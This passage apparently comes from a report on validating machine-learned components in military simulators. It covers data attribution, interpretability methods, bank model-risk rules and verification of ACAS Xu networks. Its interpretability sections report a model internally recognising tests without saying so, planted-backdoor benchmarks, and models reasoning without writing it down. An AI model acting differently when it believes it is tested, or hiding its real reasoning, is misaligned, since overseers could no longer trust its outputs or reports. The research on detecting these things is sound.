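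A distance measure also depends on which variables it includes. If the logs have no column for the sea surface, flying over water does not increase the distance. The measure can be wrong in both directions, as simple range checks would have been for the strongest hurricanes and for Dubai's 2024 rainfall. A large distance is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a small one does not justify accreditation.

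Smith and colleagues recommend comparing the training data with data from where the component will be used. Nobody has such data for a future war, but a developer can record the inputs that the component receives during simulated battles and count how many lie far from the training data. If a third do, the official knows that the simulator relies heavily on extrapolation.

### Tracing an output to its examples

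Training-data attribution works in the opposite direction. It starts with one output and estimates how much each training example contributed to it. For a straight line fitted by least squares, the calculation is exact, because every prediction is a weighted sum of the logged values. Suppose there are five log entries that follow the fourth-root law perfectly, and a developer uses the fitted line to predict the range for a target of 0.01 square meters:

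| Cross-section (m²) | Logged range (km) | Weight | Contribution (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 178 | 0.87 | 154 |
| 17.5 | 205 | 0.53 | 109 |
| 25 | 224 | 0.20 | 45 |
| 32.5 | 239 | −0.13 | −32 |
| 40 | 251 | −0.47 | −117 |

The contributions add up to 159 km, about five times the correct answer. Every log entry and the attribution are accurate. The error comes from the straight line, which the table doesn't show. A reviewer might notice that the smallest aircraft has by far the largest weight and suspect extrapolation, but would need to know the law to see how wrong the prediction is.

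For a neural network, the most direct method is to remove an example, train again and see how the output changes. With 10,000 log entries, that means 10,000 new networks. Influence functions estimate the change without retraining:

change in output ≈ (1/n) × ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of examples, ∇f(x) describes how the output for case x responds to small changes in the weights, and ∇L(z) does the same for the error on example z. H measures how sharply the average training error curves around the final weights. The formula assumes that training has reached a well-defined minimum and that removing one example moves the weights only slightly. Large networks often violate the first assumption because many sets of weights fit the data almost equally well.

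Even with full retraining, random variation between networks can hide the effect of removing an example. If two networks trained on identical data differ by 10 km in their predictions, a 5 km change after removing an example could be chance. Removing whole groups of examples and training several networks each time gives a clearer answer. Sun and colleagues did this when they withheld strong storms from a weather model's training data, and they needed 25 networks for that one question.

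Attribution is most useful for finding bad data. If a simulated pilot makes a strange turn and the training examples that most influenced that turn all come from one exercise with a faulty altimeter, the developer knows what to fix.

### Agents that produce their own data

An agent trained by reward has no fixed dataset to document. It generates its data by acting in a simulator, and the data change as its behavior does. Gebru and colleagues acknowledged that datasets that change very frequently would need different datasheet questions.

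A developer can easily record the training setup. For Toubman's simulated fighter pilots, the record would list the reward and the two enemy formations used, so readers could tell that the algorithm was trained on no others. But a similar record of the earlier pretests would not have revealed that the aircraft flip-flopped.

The setup also doesn't show which situations the agent encountered. Suppose an agent learns early in training to turn for home at half fuel. It will then almost never fly with a nearly empty tank, and may gradually forget what it learned about doing so, much as Göring and colleagues' networks got worse at one basin after retraining on another. The developer should therefore log how often the agent met each kind of situation, and when, because totals for the whole of training wouldn't show that it had almost stopped meeting some of them.

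The training simulator is the agent's data source, so the simulator's conceptual model belongs in the data record. Passing new runs in the same simulator proves little about the agent. Those runs might satisfy the ban on validating with training data, but they contain the same errors about the real world. For example, if the simulator omits reflections from the sea, every test run in it will omit them too.

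Reward-trained agents are in one respect easier to investigate than a network fitted to logs of an enemy radar, because the developer can change the simulator and train them again. If a tactic that an agent often uses disappears once the simulator includes reflections from the sea, the tactic depended on their absence. The developer has then traced the agent's behavior to an assumption that a reviewer can understand, which is more useful than tracing it to one of several million simulated moments.

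### Language models with undisclosed data

A wargame developer usually can't document a language model's training data, because the supplier keeps them secret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the latest figures, scoring 13 companies on their disclosure of 100 kinds of information about their main models. Twelve concerned how companies acquired their data, and another five concerned the data themselves: their size, languages and subject areas, whether outsiders have access, and whether the description is detailed enough to replicate them.

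| Company | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | 17% each | 20% each |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% each | 0% each |
| Average | 31% | 15% |

Without IBM, the average for data properties would be about 8 percent. The index scored models from 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Both companies have since released newer models, so the scores are better evidence of companies' disclosure habits than of what is known about current models. The index also covers only public information, and a defense customer may be able to negotiate for more.

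Access to a model's weights doesn't guarantee information about its data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. There are exceptions elsewhere, such as a Swiss public consortium that Mozilla praises for releasing its model's weights, data and training code. IBM's perfect score also shows that a company can choose to disclose this information.

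Secrecy about training data also undermines output comparison. Suppose testers ask a language model to play a commander in a historical campaign and compare its orders with the real ones. If the training text included histories of the campaign, the model may reproduce what those histories describe. None of the 13 companies disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the tests they used to measure their models' abilities. Testers could invent a campaign after the model's release, so that the training data could not include it, but then they would have no real outcome for comparison.

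Full disclosure would help testers search for such overlaps, but it would not describe the simulated commander. Mahari and colleagues observed that hundreds of records are hard to combine into one that people can use, even if every source is well documented. A list of the books and websites in the training data would also not show how cautious the commander will be when fuel runs short.

The developer can still record the exact version of the supplier's model and everything added to it, including the prompt, any extra training examples and the settings. However, the version can be difficult to identify. According to Wan and colleagues, Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI had not published a protocol for how they number and retire versions. An official who accredited a wargame that used one of these companies' online services might not find out that the model had changed. With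 an open-weight model, the developer can avoid this by saving a copy of the weights and running the game on it.

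## Tests of interpretability as a way to recover assumptions

Data documentation can't show which of two radar networks follows the fourth-root law and which follows a straight line, because both learned from the same logs. To tell them apart, someone has to work out what each network computes. If interpretability methods can describe that in words or equations, a reviewer could treat the description as a conceptual model written after training.

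### Faithful, complete and true

Suppose an analyst studies the radar network that learned a straight line and reports that it computes

R = 153 + 2.46σ,

where R is the detection range in kilometers and σ the cross-section in square meters. This describes the network perfectly, and a reviewer can use it to reject the component in seconds, because the formula gives a range of 153 km for a target that reflects nothing.

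Another analyst, who knows radar, tries the fourth-root law on the same network. The law nearly matches the network's outputs for the logged aircraft, so the analyst reports that the network has learned the radar equation. The reviewer finds nothing wrong with the radar equation and approves it, but the simulator still contains the straight line.

The straight line is a faithful explanation of the network, even though radar actually follows the fourth-root law. Using that law to explain the network would be unfaithful, because the network doesn't follow it. An explanation can also be incomplete. For example, a formula that includes only the cross-section is incomplete if the network also gives shorter ranges for low-flying aircraft.

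Conceptual model validation checks whether the described mechanism matches the real system. Testing faithfulness is closer to verification in reverse, since it checks a description against a finished model. It still matters for validation, because a reviewer's approval doesn't apply to the learned model if the description is unfaithful, and applies to only part of it if the description is incomplete. Most interpretability research tests faithfulness and leaves subject-matter experts to judge whether the mechanism is realistic.

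### Fitting equations to a network

*Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) simulated groups of four or eight particles under known forces, such as gravity and springs, and trained a graph network to predict each particle's acceleration. One part of the network takes two particles and produces a list of numbers, called a message. The network adds up the messages that reach a particle, and another part converts the total into an acceleration. Similarly, in Newtonian mechanics, each pair of bodies has a force, the forces on a body add up, and the total determines its acceleration.

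After training, the team recorded messages for 5,000 pairs of particles and used symbolic regression to find a formula for the most important number in them. The search favored formulas whose added complexity greatly reduced the error. In one list of candidates for two-dimensional gravity, replacing −184Δy/r² with −142m₂Δy/r³ cut the average error from 914 to 160. Here r is the distance between the particles, Δy is its vertical component and m₂ is the mass of one of them. Since Δy grows with distance, dividing it by r³ gives an inverse-square law.

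Cranmer's team tried four versions of the network and checked whether the search recovered the true law in eight systems:

| Version | Message | Laws recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 numbers | 0 of 8 |
| KL | 100 noisy numbers, with a penalty on the information they carry | 4 of 8 |
| L₁ | 100 numbers, with a penalty that pushes most of them to zero | 6 of 8 |
| Bottleneck | 2 numbers in two dimensions, 3 in three | 8 of 8 |

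The standard and bottleneck networks predicted about equally well. Across the eight systems, the bottleneck network's error ranged from 18 percent lower to 2 percent higher than the standard network's, so comparing their outputs would not have shown which one would yield a law. The KL network recovered a 1/r force in two dimensions even though its predictions were about 45 times worse than the standard network's.

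A short argument explains why the size of the message matters. Forces add, so if a network predicts perfectly for any number of particles, the part g that converts messages into accelerations must satisfy

g(e₁ + e₂) = g(e₁) + g(e₂)

for any two messages e₁ and e₂ that reach the same particle. That makes g linear. If a message has exactly as many numbers as the force has components, the analyst can run g backward, and each message must be the true force in stretched or rotated coordinates. With 100 numbers, endless different messages give the same force, and the search has to describe whichever ones training happened to produce. For one standard network it returned a force that depended on whether the other particle was above or below. This doesn't show that the network had the physics wrong, only that one number from a jumbled message is not a force.

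Cranmer and colleagues built the number of force components into the successful network. They acknowledge this and argue that strong built-in assumptions make recovery more likely, but do not claim to know when it will succeed.

### What the researchers supplied before finding gravity

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) applied the method to the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. They trained a graph network on 30 years of positions, then searched more than a hundred million formulas and found that Newton's law of gravitation best described the forces the network had learned.

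They had already settled a good deal before the search began:

| Supplied in advance | What it settled |
|---|---|
| Forces act between pairs of bodies and add up | No effects that need three bodies at once |
| Newton's second law, with one fixed number per body | What "mass" means in the model |
| Newton's third law | The force on one body, given the force on the other |
| Only relative positions as inputs | Absolute position and speed can't matter |
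| Random rotations of the data during training | No direction in space is special |
| Logarithms of distances and forces | Any power law becomes a straight line |
| A formula search with only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and a preference for short formulas | No sines, exponentials or long expressions |

The method mainly had to find how the force depends on distance and on the two masses. That is a real achievement, but a much narrower one than discovering mechanics from a table of positions. Lemos and colleagues write that the result was possible only because of these assumptions, particularly Newton's second and third laws and spherical symmetry. The orbit transformer discussed earlier had almost none of these assumptions built in and yielded no consistent law.

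The data also contained more theory than the paper suggests by calling them observations. They were positions at 30-minute intervals over 30 years, taken from NASA's HORIZONS service. HORIZONS calculates such positions from gravitational equations fitted to observations, so the data resemble a weather reanalysis. The experiment was therefore closer to recovering the law inside an existing simulation, which is what the developer of an emulator would want to do.

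The supplied assumptions are the most useful part of the exercise for a reviewer, because they were written down before training and a physicist can dispute each one. A developer of the radar network could write a similar list, which might state that range depends only on cross-section and on one constant for each type of radar. If the target's altitude also matters, the reviewer can object before anyone runs a search.

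The fitted masses had an average error of 9.1 percent, and the worst estimates were for bodies that hardly pull on anything else in the data, such as Venus, which has no moon. Changing such a body's mass barely changes any other orbit, so the mass can't be inferred from the orbits. An explanation can thus have exactly the right form and still contain parameters that the data don't determine. Lemos's team could see this partly because they trained the network ten times and knew the true masses. A developer who doesn't know the true values can still repeat the training and treat any parameter that changes from run to run as unknown.

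When the team replaced the network's force function with the formula and refitted the masses, the average error fell to 1.6 percent. The formula also predicted orbits better than the network, whose orbits drifted from the true ones after several months. In another experiment, Cranmer and colleagues trained a graph network to predict the density around clumps of simulated dark matter, but withheld the densest fifth of the clumps. The network's average error was 0.063 on the training data and 0.142 on the withheld clumps. A formula extracted from that network had average errors of 0.081 and 0.089.

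These results suggest that equation fitting is better used to replace a network than to explain it. Once the formula runs in the simulator in place of the network, nobody needs to check whether the two match. The developer loses a little accuracy inside the training domain but gets a written model that a reviewer can judge and a tester can verify.

The reviewer still has to decide whether the formula is true. When fitted to all the data, the dark matter formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for one that scientists had designed by hand. But its estimate of a neighbor's influence eventually falls off with about the twentieth power of distance, which no known force does. This steep falloff acts as a cutoff and probably reflects how the researchers had smoothed the density before training. The formula may therefore summarize the data well without describing a mechanism.

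The approach also needs a quantity that a short formula can describe. Radar range is a promising case, but an enemy pilot's choice between attacking and withdrawing probably isn't.

### Input attribution and its sanity checks

Where no short formula exists, an analyst can still ask which inputs an output depends on and how strongly. The simplest attribution method changes one input slightly and measures the change in the output.

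Attribution can expose the radar network's wrong structure even in the middle of the training domain, where the straight line and the fourth-root law predict nearly the same range. Under the fourth-root law, a 1 percent larger cross-section increases the range by 0.25 percent, whatever the size of the aircraft. Under the straight line, the increase is 0.14 percent at 10 square meters and 0.39 percent at 40. The reviewer doesn't need access to the weights but does need to know that the increase should be 0.25 percent.

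Without such a number to compare against, attribution reveals much less. Suppose it shows that altitude strongly affects the network's predicted ranges. The network may have a defensible reason for using altitude, since the ground can hide a low-flying aircraft, or it may be wrongly using altitude as a sign of size, as in an earlier example. Altitude could get the same importance score in either case.

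Attribution methods for images usually produce a heat map of the pixels that supposedly mattered. In a 2018 test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and made the maps again. A faithful map should change completely, because the network no longer contains anything it learned. The maps from some popular methods hardly changed. They had been highlighting edges in the picture, which look like sensible evidence to a human viewer.

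Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that the problem extends well beyond heat maps. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis tested many brain regions without correcting for chance, so it found some that seemed to respond to social emotions. According to Méloux and colleagues, attribution, linear probes, sparse autoencoders (described below) and even experiments that intervene on a network can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

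Their remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. The analyst states an alternative hypothesis about what the network computes, tests the explanation against it and reports the uncertainty. They also want researchers to ask whether a question about a network has a single answer. Cranmer's standard network is an example where it doesn't, because a hundred numbers can encode the same force in endless ways.

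An accrediting official could adopt the least expensive of these tests immediately by writing a contract that requires the supplier to run its explanation method on both the trained component and an untrained copy, and to submit both results. If the results also suggest that the untrained copy has learned about radar, the official can disregard the explanation of the trained component. Passing this test proves that the explanation depends on training, but it doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful to how the component works.

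### Features and circuits

Other methods examine the calculations inside a network. As the network processes an input, each neuron produces a number called an activation. Analysts look for features, which are neurons or combinations of neurons that respond to something recognizable. They label each feature by what it responds to, then strengthen it or switch it off to see whether the output changes as the label predicts. A circuit is a chain of features in which some affect others on the way to the output.

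For years, many researchers thought single neurons were too muddled to study, because one neuron could respond to several unrelated things. They often used sparse autoencoders instead, which are separate networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. This adds a faithfulness problem, because the analyst studies an approximation of the network.

In 2026, several researchers argued that neurons are more readable than most of the field had thought. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, is the most optimistic. It reports that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer of an image network with ordinary design improvements were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in an older design. Cammarata calls the general claim a working hypothesis. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable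 Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested descriptions of neurons by prediction, for example by simulating a neuron's firing from its description and comparing the result with its actual firing. This is a sound test of faithfulness because a vague or wrong description will predict badly.

A description of when a neuron fires can leave out what the neuron does. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in a Llama language model that pushes the output toward the word "John", both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the neuron doesn't mention John. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although the neurons involved mostly represent related concepts.

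Even a correct list of features does not show what a model assumes about how those features combine. Suppose a learned pilot has one feature for low fuel and another for nearby enemies. A tactician will agree that both matter, but still needs to review how the pilot combines them, for example whether it abandons a wingman when fuel is low. To find that out, the analyst needs to identify the circuit that combines the features and check it over the whole range of situations in which people will use the simulator.

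### Planted mechanisms

Researchers can test whether such methods work by planting a behavior in a network and asking someone to find it, much as Barlas planted errors in models of an epidemic. Recent tests of this kind mostly use language models, and the methods tested translate a model's internal activity into text.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a set of activations into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards close reconstructions but doesn't explicitly reward faithful or readable descriptions, so in principle a description could produce a close reconstruction and still mislead people.

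In the planted test, automated investigators had to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately trained to behave badly. Investigators with the translator did better than those without it, and could succeed even without the model's training data. Wargame developers usually lack that data too, but they would also need the model's activations, so they would need an open-weight model or a cooperative supplier.

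The same team used the translator on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it had classified the situation as a test, although its written answer didn't mention this. They checked these cases with other methods. If a simulated commander in a wargame takes risks because the model has classified the scenario as a game, the orders are weak evidence of how a real commander would act.

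*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) made the explanations easier to check by generating sample texts that should strongly trigger a given pattern of activity. A tester can run those texts through the original model to see whether they do. In a test with backdoors (hidden behaviors planted by extra training), the method recovered the planted content more often than a search through a large body of text did. Feng also reports that the generated texts triggered 89 percent of a set of sparse autoencoder features that the method had not trained on.

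These results are encouraging about faithfulness, but a planted behavior is in some respects an easy target. It is usually narrow, and the researchers who planted it know when the investigator has found it. An assumption such as "the enemy will not attack at night" may come from thousands of books, and nobody has a known answer to check the investigator's finding against. Defense developers could build a more relevant benchmark from the earlier pilot example. They would train some simulated pilots to turn for home based on fuel and others based on time, then give an interpretability team the networks without saying which is which.

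Showing that a description of a model's assumptions is complete remains harder than showing that it is accurate. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) found that language models have a privileged set of internal representations that they can report and reason with, alongside much more automatic processing. A description that covered only the reportable representations could be accurate and still omit whatever makes a simulated commander cautious.

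Two leading teams have moved away from seeking full descriptions of neural networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team, which had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, now favors work likely to help with safety within about 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult to produce. Translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

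Lindsey also noted that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A wargame developer should therefore not assume that the commander's stated reasons are the real ones.

A monitor is useful if it catches some problems that would otherwise go unnoticed. Justifying the use of a simulator where no data exist is a much higher standard, because the explanation of the learned component has to cover every mechanism that matters there. If interpretability tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main method of monitoring, they can't justify accreditation by themselves. They can help a reviewer identify specific suspected problems, which testers can then check by changing the scenario.

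### Models that are readable from the start

A developer can avoid the faithfulness problem by choosing a model people can read directly. *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023), which used such methods to recover the equation of Mars's orbit, describes several options. Sparse regression starts from a list of candidate terms, like the method Göring and colleagues tested, and pushes most of the coefficients to zero. Other programs also search for the form of the equation. One of them, AI Feynman, uses a neural network to test for properties such as symmetry that let it split the search into simpler ones.

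If the list for the radar logs contains the fourth root of the cross-section, sparse regression on perfect data can return R = 100σ^(1/4), with every other term at zero. If the list contains only whole powers, it can return

R = 137 + 4.44σ − 0.040σ².

This curve stays within 2 km of the correct range for all the logged aircraft, but it gives 137 km for the stealthy target, where the law gives 32 km. The list lacked a necessary term, as in one of Göring's experiments, but here the formula is readable, so a reviewer can easily catch the error before anyone uses the model. The formula implies that a target that reflects nothing can still be detected, and that aircraft become harder to detect as they grow beyond about 56 square meters.

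A direct search for equations soon becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. In an example from Cranmer and colleagues, a relationship consists of two unknown functions with a billion candidate formulas each, so searching for both together means considering 10¹⁸ combinations. When they ran a formula search on raw data from six particles, without a graph network to divide up the problem, the search returned a meaningless equation that fitted badly.

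Models also become harder to read as they grow. Jakeman and colleagues point out that people call linear models interpretable because each coefficient shows how much an input matters, but that this is less clear with thousands of parameters. They want developers who claim that a model is more interpretable to justify the claim thoroughly. A reasonable test of such a claim would be to plant a wrong term in the model and see whether a reviewer finds it in the time available.

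### Reading a conceptual model out of ordinary code

Recovering a conceptual model is much easier when a person wrote the program. Neykova and Groen (2025), in *Reversed Model Verification by Inferring Conceptual Models from Simulation Code*, gave a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, the code of Flee, a simulation of how people flee from conflicts. The code had 18 files and about 5,000 lines. They asked for diagrams of three things: the order of events in each time step, how a simulated person chooses a route, and how the program's parts fit together. They then compared the diagrams with the code and with published ones, and counted the faults:

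| Fault | Time loop | Route choice | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong arrows | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong labels on arrows | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Items that don't belong in a diagram | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Missing concepts | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Vague concepts | 2 | 0 | 1 |

A wrong arrow can reverse a cause and its effect, so a reviewer could not accept these diagrams without checking them. But they also contained assumptions that the published diagrams lacked. The closest published diagram showed the route choice as a single box labeled "pick destination", while the language model's diagram showed how the code weighs each possible route. It also included a special kind of location that existing papers had not clearly described.

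This small study covered one program, Flee, which Neykova and Groen chose because they knew its code well. They also judged the results themselves. Papers about Flee had been public for years, so the language model may have learned some of the answers from them. Current models are far more capable and would probably make fewer mistakes, although their diagrams could still differ between runs.

The researchers suspected that clear comments and meaningful file names help a language model considerably, but they did not test this. One way to test it would be to remove the comments, replace every name with a random one and ask for the diagrams again. Names matter because they record what the programmer had in mind. An expert who sees a variable called "conflict_zone" can ask whether the program treats conflict zones sensibly. A network's weights have no such names, so the interpretability methods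 described above have to supply them.

If a simulator calls a neural network to decide when a pilot withdraws, a language model that reads the code can list the network's inputs and describe what the program does with its output. The withdrawal decision itself would appear in the diagram as one box, like "pick destination". The diagram would still be useful, because reviewers could check the hand-written parts in the usual way and see exactly which decisions the simulator leaves to the network.

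## How banking and aviation accept models without a stated theory

When a hand-written program contains a neural network, reviewers can read everything except the part the network handles, such as a simulated pilot's decision to withdraw. Banks have the same difficulty with learned models that help decide who gets a loan, and aviation researchers have it with networks that steer drones away from collisions. Both fields have tried substitutes for a stated theory, though under easier conditions than those in a combat simulator.

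### Conceptual soundness in banking

For 15 years, US bank supervisors expected a check much like conceptual model validation. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7. It named three core elements of validation. Evaluation of conceptual soundness, the element that resembles conceptual model validation, examines the model's design. Outcomes analysis is the same as output comparison. Ongoing monitoring repeats the checks while the model is in use.

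To evaluate conceptual soundness, validators needed the bank to document a model's theory, key assumptions, data and calculations. The validators, who generally had no part in building the model, then compared it with alternative theories, questioned the choice of variables and asked whether the data resembled the bank's own customers or markets. Where appropriate, they also varied the inputs, sometimes to extreme values, to check that the outputs stayed reasonable. Barlas recommended these checks, called structure-oriented behavior tests, which allowed validators to evaluate conceptual soundness from the model's behavior as well as its documents.

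Suppose a bank trains a network to predict which borrowers will default. The developer can't write down how the network weighs income against debt, but can explain why it receives those two variables and not, say, the applicant's postal code. A validator can object to a variable without understanding the network. Even if the validator approves the variables, the network may use them badly. If only wealthy customers in the training data had large debts, the network may predict lower risk for applicants with more debt. A validator could catch this by raising one applicant's debt, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether the predicted risk falls.

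Banks could also use a model that they lacked the data to validate fully, provided that they told its users about this and added other controls, such as limits on its use. The defense manual for operational testing is stricter, since a lack of live data may prevent accreditation.

### The 2026 replacement

The 2011 guidance assumed that a model had a theory to document. By 2021 the OCC's *Model Risk Management*, a handbook for bank examiners, acknowledged that the conceptual soundness of AI models may be difficult to evaluate because their theory and logic "may not be transparent". It told examiners to discuss with each bank how its staff had come to understand such models. How much explanation was needed depended on the model's use, and a decision to grant credit required a thorough explanation.

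In April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced the 2011 guidance. It keeps conceptual soundness as a component of validation but ties it less closely to theory. Under SR 26-2, evaluating a model's theoretical construction "may be important for some models", while for others "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. Neither Defense Department Instruction 5000.61 nor the manual for operational testing offers interpretability as an alternative.

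The sentence permits a substitute without setting a standard for it. A bank could run a weak attribution method, file the result and claim to have followed the guidance. A bank that ignored the guidance would also risk little, because supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative and agentic AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also withdrew the examiners' handbook and said the agencies planned to request information on how banks use AI.

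In July 2025 the European Central Bank (ECB) added a section on machine learning to its guide for the internal models that banks use for credit and market risk. The ECB expects machine learning models to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity.

### What validators can do with a learned model

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, reviews ways to make models explainable. The simplest is to require a readable model, such as a decision tree. For a neural network, a validator can use attribution methods. One popular method, SHAP, divides a prediction among the inputs, so an insurer could tell a customer that driving history accounted for 40 percent of the influence on a premium. Such explanations may misrepresent how the model works, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues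 warn that they can also change drastically after a small change in the data. They suggest using several methods together, which helps only if the methods don't share a fault.

Another option is a challenger model, usually a simpler one that does the same job. The developer has to show how much better the complex model performs, including on inputs very different from the usual ones. For the radar network, the fourth-root law would be a natural challenger. However, a challenger can have the same faults as the model it is compared with. Two credit models fitted to the same prosperous years may give similar results and both fail in a recession. The 2011 guidance warned banks against taking false comfort from a close match.

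Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also propose waivers for models that fall slightly short on explainability but clearly outperform simpler ones. In return, the bank would test these models often for stability, monitor their outputs, keep people involved and install automatic cut-offs for extreme situations. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could restrict the types of loan covered or set an output floor, a minimum below which the result can't fall. At least one bank, Intesa Sanpaolo, has already used machine learning to calculate capital for credit risk.

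A capital floor works because supervisors know which direction is safe to err in, since more capital protects the bank. A combat simulator often has no such direction. Overstating the range of an enemy radar is cautious when planning a raid, but in a study comparing two aircraft it could make the stealthier one look like a waste of money.

### A decision table and its compressed copy

In aviation, the best-studied example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells a drone how to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. About once a second, it issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. It bases the choice on the distance to the intruder, two angles, the two aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and its own previous advisory.

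ACAS Xu does have a stated theory. Its designers described encounters as a Markov decision process, which assigns probabilities to what may happen next and costs to outcomes. A computer then calculated the expected cost of each advisory in each situation and stored the results in five tables, one for each previous advisory. The system looks up the current situation and picks the advisory with the lowest cost. According to Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, each table covers

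10 × 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 ≈ 90 million situations,

where the factors are the number of values allowed for each of the six remaining inputs.

The collision avoidance tables are too large for older aircraft computers. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) gives their size as over 2 gigabytes, compared with about 3 megabytes for a set of 45 neural networks that approximate them. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons. Because the networks emulate the tables, a reviewer can judge the theory behind the tables and then check how closely the networks match them. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), the networks performed as well as the original table in simulated encounters.

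The certified system described by Boniol and colleagues still uses the tables. The networks are a research prototype. The work on them is evidence of what checking can find, but not of what an aviation authority has accepted.

A table gives the tester the right answer for every situation it contains. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the networks with the table. The networks matched it in 92 to 99 percent of situations where the table's answer was no maneuver, but in only 57 to 70 percent of those where it was a turn. An overall average would hide this difference. If nine situations in ten needed no maneuver, a network that matched the table on 98 percent of those and 58 percent of the others would still score 94 percent.

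A weak left turn in place of a strong one counts as a disagreement in these figures, so not all of the errors are dangerous. The networks also come from an early version of the system and allow nine values for the time until loss of vertical separation, whereas the tables have ten. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from the difference between versions.

### Proving properties of the networks

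Researchers also listed ten properties that the networks should have. One requires the system to advise a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) describes another, that the system should advise a strong right turn when the intruder approaches from the left.

A computer can prove that such a property holds for every input in a stated range, including values between the table's entries. Each neuron in these networks either outputs zero or passes on a weighted sum of its inputs. As long as no neuron switches, the whole network is a linear formula, so the range of inputs divides into many regions with one formula each. Within each region, a standard optimization method can check whether any input breaks the property, and the property is proved if none does in any region.

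*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) reports such a search over the networks. Some networks satisfied the listed properties, but others violated the second, the third (about an intruder straight ahead) or the fourth. The search found violations of the third and fourth properties after examining a single region, but it took about 10,000 regions for most of the networks that violated the second.

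The list itself turned out to be a doubtful standard. Boniol and colleagues checked its ten properties against the five tables and found that four of them (the first, second, fifth and seventh) fail on at least one table. A network that copied the tables perfectly would therefore violate the list. Researchers had proved some of the properties only for particular networks, so a failure elsewhere doesn't contradict those proofs. Some properties also concern how the system ranks its advisories, and Boniol's method kept only the winning one. But each violation the method reported was also present in the original tables.

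A written specification can therefore be wrong, like any conceptual model. Someone with knowledge of flying has to decide whether the table or the property describes what a safe aircraft should do.

Boniol and colleagues also showed that the networks may be unnecessary. They converted each table into a binary decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no questions that stores repeated parts only once. The diagrams reproduce every advisory exactly and shrink each table from 944 megabytes to less than 3. They omit the costs, which ACAS Xu needs when it faces several intruders. The diagrams' code is about 1.5 million lines long, too long for a person to review by reading. A computer, however, can check a property against all 90 million situations in a table.

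### From single advisories to whole encounters

Each property on the list concerns one advisory at one moment, but a collision results from a series of advisories. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examines whole encounters. It assumes conditions that favor the networks, with perfect sensors, instant compliance with each advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

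The researchers worked backward from the collisions. They divided all the ways in which the aircraft could come within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude into 1,267,200 cases. For each case, they calculated where the aircraft would have been one second earlier and whether the networks would have given the advisory that led to the collision. They repeated this until no earlier position was possible or the aircraft were out of range, more than 60,760 feet apart. They rounded the networks' inputs to a grid to keep the number of cases finite. They then replayed any collision they found with the original networks.

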